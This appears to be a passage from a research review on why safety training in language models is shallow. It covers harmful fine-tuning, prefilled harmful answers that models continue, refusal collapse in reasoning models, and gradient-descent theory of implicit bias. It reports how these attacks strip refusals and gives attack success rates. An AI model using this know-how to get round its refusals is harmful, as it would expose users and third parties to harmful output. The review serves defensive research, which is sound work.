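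The best support for the diagnosis comes from the harmful data, where a warm-up is useless and the position of the constraint matters. A weak constraint on every token (β = 0.1) left the rate at 86.2%. A strong constraint on every token (β = 2) held it to 0.5%, but the same setting reduced GSM8K accuracy to 2.1%, so the model had learned almost nothing. Constraining mainly the opening of the answer protected refusals and still let the model learn.

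Standard fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets barely degraded Gemma, moving its rate from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%, so the constraint had almost nothing to fix. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model, or possibly on the settings, since the team trained Gemma at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama. The method only helps when a provider runs the fine-tuning, because anyone who holds the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

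### Later explanations of shallowness

Qi and colleagues attributed shallowness to the content of the training data, while Bochen Lyu and colleagues derive it from the way language models continue text. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of what follows, and a correct token that already has high probability produces only a small gradient. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, a factor of 0.95 for a token the model assigned 5% probability and 0.01 for one it assigned 99%. Nearly all the learning therefore takes place in the first few tokens, where the base model still assigns a refusal low probability.

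Their theorem assumes that, after some position in the answer, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the later probabilities is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the network's scores depend on its weights. They show that this holds through many training steps, both when the model learns to imitate refusals and when it is trained with a common method that uses pairs of good and bad answers. The second result is more informative, because training on pairs explicitly lowers the probability of entire harmful answers, so one might have expected it to reach deeper.

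With ε = 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14, which tightens the bound substantially. But when Bochen Lyu and colleagues measured Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the bound is no tighter than one that holds without the assumption. They acknowledge that their data support only a "soft" version of the assumption, since ordinary language offers many ways to say the same thing. The theorem also restricts how far training may move the weights in total. It therefore offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't prove that real chat models must be shallow. The same paper finds that an answer can begin safely and become harmful later, so protecting the opening isn't enough.

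In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also argue that the training signal weakens at later positions, leaving safety training unfinished there. In Llama-3.1-8B they found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and 0.5 further on, so the pattern also appears in a newer model than Llama 2. They locate the unfinished parts by looking for "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising these tokens while the model wrote its answers cut the success rate of one attack from 47.5% to 0.2%.

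The effect is striking, but these tokens are doubtful evidence of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to one, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the aligned model does. Bach and colleagues also found more of these tokens at the start of answers, where alignment had changed the model most.

Their tests of newer models are more informative. When given much of a harmful answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued it 90.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B 96.1%, compared with 23.0% for Llama 2. A training method built on the same idea lowered the two newer models' rates to 14.8% and 16.4%, though another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was still at 44.3%. The method lowered Llama 2's rate to 0.5%, only slightly below the 0.8% they got with safety recovery examples.

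A simpler defence raises a question about the diagnosis. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the model's raw scores for a few refusal words, such as "I" and "cannot", move away from their original values. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 had a harmful-response rate of 23.7%. Penalising changes to the score for "I" alone kept the rate to 2.9%. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the rate was 0.0% with the same penalty and 62.3% without it.

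The success of a constraint on refusal words may not show that refusals depend on a few opening words, because the penalty applies at every position in the answer, and Bach and Tran found that constraining randomly chosen tokens also improved safety. They don't know why. Perhaps constraining any set of scores keeps the whole model closer to where it started, in which case the success with refusal words would be little evidence of where safety resides. The experiments that vary the position of the constraint are better evidence that safety training is shallow than those that vary the words.

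### Models that reason before they answer

These experiments on depth all treat the first tokens of the answer as the point where a model settles on refusing or complying. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, which could give them time to reconsider. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether they do in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of each of four open-weight models, with roughly 7 to 20 billion weights, at the first token of its thinking. The classifier's predictions of whether the model would eventually refuse had a balanced accuracy of up to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The text of that first token was almost no help in predicting refusal.

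They then cut the thinking off at various points and sampled several answers from each. Once the first 20% of a train of thought was fixed, the answers that continued from it mostly agreed on whether to refuse. Some trains of thought swung between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71–92% of those swings had no significant effect on the outcome. Turning thinking on left the usual verdict unchanged for 70–97% of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

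A model can decide early without being shallowly aligned, though. As Ri and colleagues point out, many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, and a model may be right to decide on them at once. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) concentrated on 32 requests per model for which the outcome varied from one chain of thought to the next. A small Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 often decided in its first sentence, and slight differences in wording could determine the outcome. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, decided gradually. Training may therefore be able to spread the decision over more of the reasoning, at least for borderline cases, but two models are too few to be sure.

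Refusal can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked an internal signal of refusal through the reasoning of about ten models. In the poorly aligned models, the signal stayed about as high as in safe models during the reasoning, then collapsed over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small share of the network's attention components, and switching off 3% of them brought attack success below 10%. The poorly aligned models had apparently detected the harm but failed to refuse when they answered, much as Guo and colleagues describe for fine-tuned chat models.

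The position of the peak in KL divergence therefore depends on where training has put the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of each request and a verdict before it answers. The change from the untrained model spreads across the assessment, peaks near the verdict and fades afterwards. *ShallowDefend* presents this concentration as a strength, because the verdict controls everything after it. It also means that if the verdict is wrong, the answer comes from a model the training has barely changed.

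## Which solution does gradient descent choose, and does that explain fragile alignment?

Fine-tuning a chat model on mathematics could produce a model that still refuses harmful requests, or one that is equally accurate but no longer refuses them. The outcome depends on the training method's implicit bias, its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the training data.

Even a model with two weights has an implicit bias. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has the input (1, 2) and the target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient is always a multiple of the input, so the weights move only along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (1, 2), the smallest solution. From (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that start. With this second start, the output for the input (2,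 −1), which is at right angles to the training input, is 6 both before and after training.

If chat models worked like this, fine-tuning on mathematics would not change their answers to unrelated requests. But in a network with several layers, the weights multiply one another, so the gradient changes direction as the weights move. This makes it much harder to predict where training ends.

### Training past a perfect score

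Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens after a classifier already gets every training example right. Their networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x)

Many standard networks have this property without the constants added at each layer, and L is then the number of layers. Doubling all the weights of such a three-layer network makes its output eight times larger but doesn't change any classification, because only the sign of the output matters.

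Let each label y be +1 or −1. The score q = y·f(θ; x) is then positive when the network is right, and q_min is the lowest score in the training set. Larger weights inflate the scores, so Lyu and Li divide by the length of the weight vector to get the normalised margin:

γ(θ) = q_min(θ) / ‖θ‖^L

This quantity can dip briefly, so they follow a smoothed version that replaces q_min with log(1/E). Here E is the training error, the sum of e^(−q) over all examples. The lowest score dominates that sum because a score of 5 contributes 0.0067 and a score of 10 contributes only 0.000045.

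Training continues after a perfect score because E is still above zero. Lyu and Li split the movement of the weights into changes in length and changes in direction. They prove that once E is below 1, the smoothed margin never falls, and that it rises whenever the direction changes. Roughly, the examples closest to being misclassified supply nearly all of the gradient, so a change of direction moves them further from being misclassified. As the weights grow without limit, the gap between the smoothed and the true margin approaches zero.

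Lyu and Li show that the weights approach the direction of a KKT point, which meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. For a linear classifier, any KKT point has the largest possible margin. A deeper network can have many KKT points with different margins, and training may end at one whose margin is not the largest.

The process is also very slow because the length of the weights grows only as (log t)^(1/L). In a test on handwritten digits with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the error fell increased the margin to about 0.0012.

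### What counts as simple

In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a case in which training does reach the largest margin. Their two-layer network uses leaky ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and scale negative ones down. A straight boundary can separate the two classes, and the data are symmetric, meaning that for every input x, the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. If the initial weights are small enough, the network ends up as the linear classifier with the largest margin. For a network with m units, this happens with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), or 99.9% for 11 units.

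While the weights are tiny, the gradient turns every unit towards the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, or towards the opposite direction. The network then acts like two units facing opposite ways. If φ is the leaky ReLU and a is its slope for negative numbers, then φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + a)z, so the bends in the two units cancel and leave a straight line.

Without symmetry, this preference for straight boundaries can reduce the margin. Lyu and colleagues take any dataset that a straight boundary can separate and add three points with the same label. One lies far from the best straight boundary, and the other two lie very close to it, far out along it in opposite directions. A bent boundary would now have a larger margin, but training from small weights still tends to produce the straight one. If the two nearby points are a distance ε from this boundary, moving either one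 slightly more than ε toward it changes that point's classification.

The meaning of "simple" also depends on the model. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) studied how to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers. The model represents the table as W = UUᵀ and trains U. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns that add up to it, and its nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of those patterns. A 2017 conjecture was that training from tiny initial values finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

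Li and colleagues argue that training keeps the rank low instead. If the whole table is visible and U starts so small that every pattern has strength α, a pattern whose true strength is μ appears at a time of about

(1/2μ) log(1/α)

With α at one millionth, a pattern of strength 2 appears at around time 3.5 and a pattern of strength 1 at around 6.9. At time 5, the model has learned the stronger one to 1.99 and the weaker one to only 0.02. Under some technical assumptions, the same order provably holds when much of the table is hidden. Training first settles on a table of rank 1 and adds a second pattern only if one pattern cannot fit the data. In models that multiply three or more matrices together, this happens even when the initial weights are not as small.

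Their counterexample to the conjecture is a four-by-four table with six visible entries, each either 1 or 100. One completion has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. Another has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Training from very small initial values finds the rank-1 completion, which has 10,000 in four of the blank cells. Its low rank makes it simple by one reasonable standard, but few people would have guessed those four numbers from the visible ones.

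### When the solution changes late

The solution that gradient descent favors can also change partway through training. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does poorly on new data until much later, when it improves quite suddenly. Lyu, Jin and colleagues reproduced this with addition modulo 97 in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). Within a million steps, the network had learned all of its training sums but did no better than chance on the others. After about ten times as many steps, its accuracy on the others jumped to 100%.

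Their explanation depends on large initial weights and weak weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step. Let α be the scale of the initial weights and λ the strength of the decay. With large weights, a very slight change in their direction alters the outputs enough to fit the data. The features that the network computes from its input hardly change, so it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Meanwhile, the scale of the weights shrinks as αe^(−λt). Once it is down to about 1, slight changes of direction no longer suffice, and the network has to learn new features. It then moves towards a KKT point of the same margin problem that Lyu and Li studied. Setting αe^(−λt) equal to 1 gives the time of the change:

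t ≈ (1/λ) log α

Lyu and colleagues prove that the change is sharp. For very large α, the network still behaves like a fixed-feature model at 99% of this time but has reached the new kind of solution by 101%.

One of their experiments can be used to check the formula. They trained a model to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1. The formula gives t ≈ 23,000, and each step advances time by 0.1, so the change should come after roughly 230,000 steps. The model fitted the visible entries in about ten steps, and its error on the hidden ones dropped after about a million steps. The estimate is too low by a factor of about four, which is reasonable because the theorem concerns the limit of very large α.

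The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues also built a dataset of 32 training examples that suited the early, fixed-feature solution. The network's accuracy on new data reached 100%, then fell with further training to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. They call this "misgrokking".

Misgrokking is an appealing model of lost refusals because the network loses good behaviour that its training error doesn't measure, but the timing doesn't match. Misgrokking happens only after weight decay has shrunk large initial weights, whereas fine-tuned chat models can lose many of their refusals in the first ten steps.

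### Drifting towards flatter solutions

Weight decay has a different effect in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and are standard in modern models. If every part of the network has such a layer, multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so shrinking the weights doesn't directly make the solution simpler. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) show in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that weight decay and normalisation together steer training towards flatter solutions.

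Sharpness measures how steeply the error rises when the weights move away from a solution. With one weight w and an error of ½hw², the sharpness is h, and each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is 10, a learning rate of 0.19 multiplies w by −0.9, so w changes sign at each step but shrinks toward zero. A learning rate of 0.21 multiplies w by −1.1, so it moves further from zero at each step. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at η = 2/h, which is 0.2 in this example.

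In a normalised network, weight decay pushes training up to this boundary. It shrinks the weights, so each step changes their direction more, and the effective learning rate rises until it reaches 2/h. The solutions lie along the floor of a valley, and the weights now bounce between its walls. Each pair of bounces moves them slightly along the floor, towards places where the walls are less steep. Bigger bounces produce bigger gradients, which make the weights larger and lower the effective learning rate again, so training stays near the boundary without breaking down.

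Lyu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their network classified all of its training images correctly after about 680 steps. Over about the next 47,000 steps, its accuracy on new images rose from 69.1% to 72.0% as the sharpness fell. Accuracy reached 84.3% after a later burst of instability. The effect disappeared without normalisation or without weight decay. The theorem assumes that every step uses the whole dataset and that the weights are already near the valley floor.

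In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, the noise from random batches of examples also makes the weights drift towards flatter solutions. In *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied Local SGD, in which several machines train separate copies of the network and average their weights at intervals. Engineers introduced it to reduce communication between machines, but found that it sometimes also gave more accurate models. Gu and colleagues explain that averaging strengthens the drift without changing the weights' random movement. They found an advantage only with a small learning rate and long enough training. At the learning rates that suited ordinary SGD best, Local SGD improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

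The theory led to a practical rule for how long the machines should work alone. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *A Quadratic Synchronization Rule for Distributed Deep Learning*, set the number of separate steps to

H = (c/η)²

subject to a minimum, where c is a constant that the engineer tunes. With c = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the machines average their weights every 100 steps, and when the learning rate halves, every 400. In theory, this makes the drift K times as strong as in ordinary SGD, where K is the number of machines.

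They applied the rule to a Transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. It cut training time from 26.7 to 20.2 hours on 16 graphics processors and from 8.6 to 5.5 hours on 64. Accuracy rose by 1.12 percentage points on 16 processors and by 0.84 on 64. With 16 processors, the machines exchanged only 10.4% as much data as in standard training.

Developers of large language models mostly use Adam and its variants, which adapt the step size separately for each weight. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) prove in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that Adam, like SGD, drifts towards flatter solutions once the training error is small, but that it reduces a different measure of sharpness. On a regression problem in which only a few inputs matter, Adam found sparser solutions than SGD and generalised better. We therefore can't assume that results about SGD apply to chat models.

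Flatness on the fine-tuning data doesn't protect refusals either. All the solutions on the valley floor do equally well on the mathematics problems, so the weights can drift along it and the model can lose refusals without the training error rising. But this drift is too slow to explain the early damage. In the theory for SGD, it takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. That is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and the fine-tuning experiments used far lower rates, at which the drift would take even longer.

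### From a fragile classifier to a fragile refusal

The closest of Lyu's theorems to a safety failure concerns adversarial robustness, a network's ability to give the same answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent can produce a fragile classifier even when a much more robust one exists.

The data form k clusters in d-dimensional space. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, each at distance √d from the origin, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A robust network would have a separate detector for each cluster. Gradient descent instead makes every unit for the positive class respond to the average of all the positive centres, and likewise for the negative class. The network classifies ordinary data almost perfectly, but an attacker can fool it by moving an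 input slightly away from every centre of its own class and towards every centre of the other, because these small changes add up.

In one of their experiments, d is 3,072 and there are k = 10 clusters, five in each class. If we ignore the noise around each centre, a change of length √(d/k), about 17.5, is enough to flip the averaging network's answer. The centres are about 78 apart, so a classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand any change of up to about 39. The ratio between these two thresholds grows in proportion to √k.

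This is compatible with the theorem that training increases the margin. Lyu and Li had pointed out that a larger normalised margin guarantees a larger minimum distance between each training example and the boundary, and they observed better robustness after longer training. But the guaranteed distance can be far below what another network could achieve, because the normalised margin measures scores relative to the size of the weights, not to distances between inputs. Earlier researchers had used the margin theorem to show that networks trained indefinitely on similar data become fragile. Li and colleagues show that this happens within a finite number of steps, and they identify the averaging that causes it.

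They also found that if the labels name the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent learns a separate detector for each cluster, and the network becomes as robust as possible up to a constant factor. An averaging network can also fit these finer labels almost perfectly, so the labels alone don't force the robust solution. Gradient descent reaches it through the same implicit bias that produced the fragile solution with coarse labels. On real images of digits and objects, larger networks trained with ten labels also withstood attacks better than those trained with two.

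By analogy, the coarse labels could correspond to safety training that teaches a model only whether to refuse, and the finer ones to training that also teaches it what kind of harm a request involves. Li and colleagues did not test language models, however. Fragility to adversarial attacks also differs from fragility to fine-tuning, because an attack changes the input and leaves the weights alone, while fine-tuning changes the weights and the harmful request stays the same. A network could therefore be robust to one and fragile to the other.

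Because of their assumptions, the theorems also don't apply directly to chat models. The feature-averaging proof covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, and it requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰. The margin theorem covers deep networks, but they must be homogeneous, and a Transformer's attention mechanism isn't. It applies only after the network classifies every training example correctly, which is often impossible with language data because the same text can have several reasonable continuations. The theorem also mainly describes the result of very long training.

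Most of these proofs also start from different weights than fine-tuning does. They begin with random weights, either very small or very large, or with weights already close to a solution, while fine-tuning begins with weights that already encode a language and a habit of refusing. A theory of fragile alignment has to explain why training from there weakens that habit. Springer and colleagues had to assume part of the explanation, and Lyu's theorems don't supply it because none of them includes a second behaviour that is absent from the training data.
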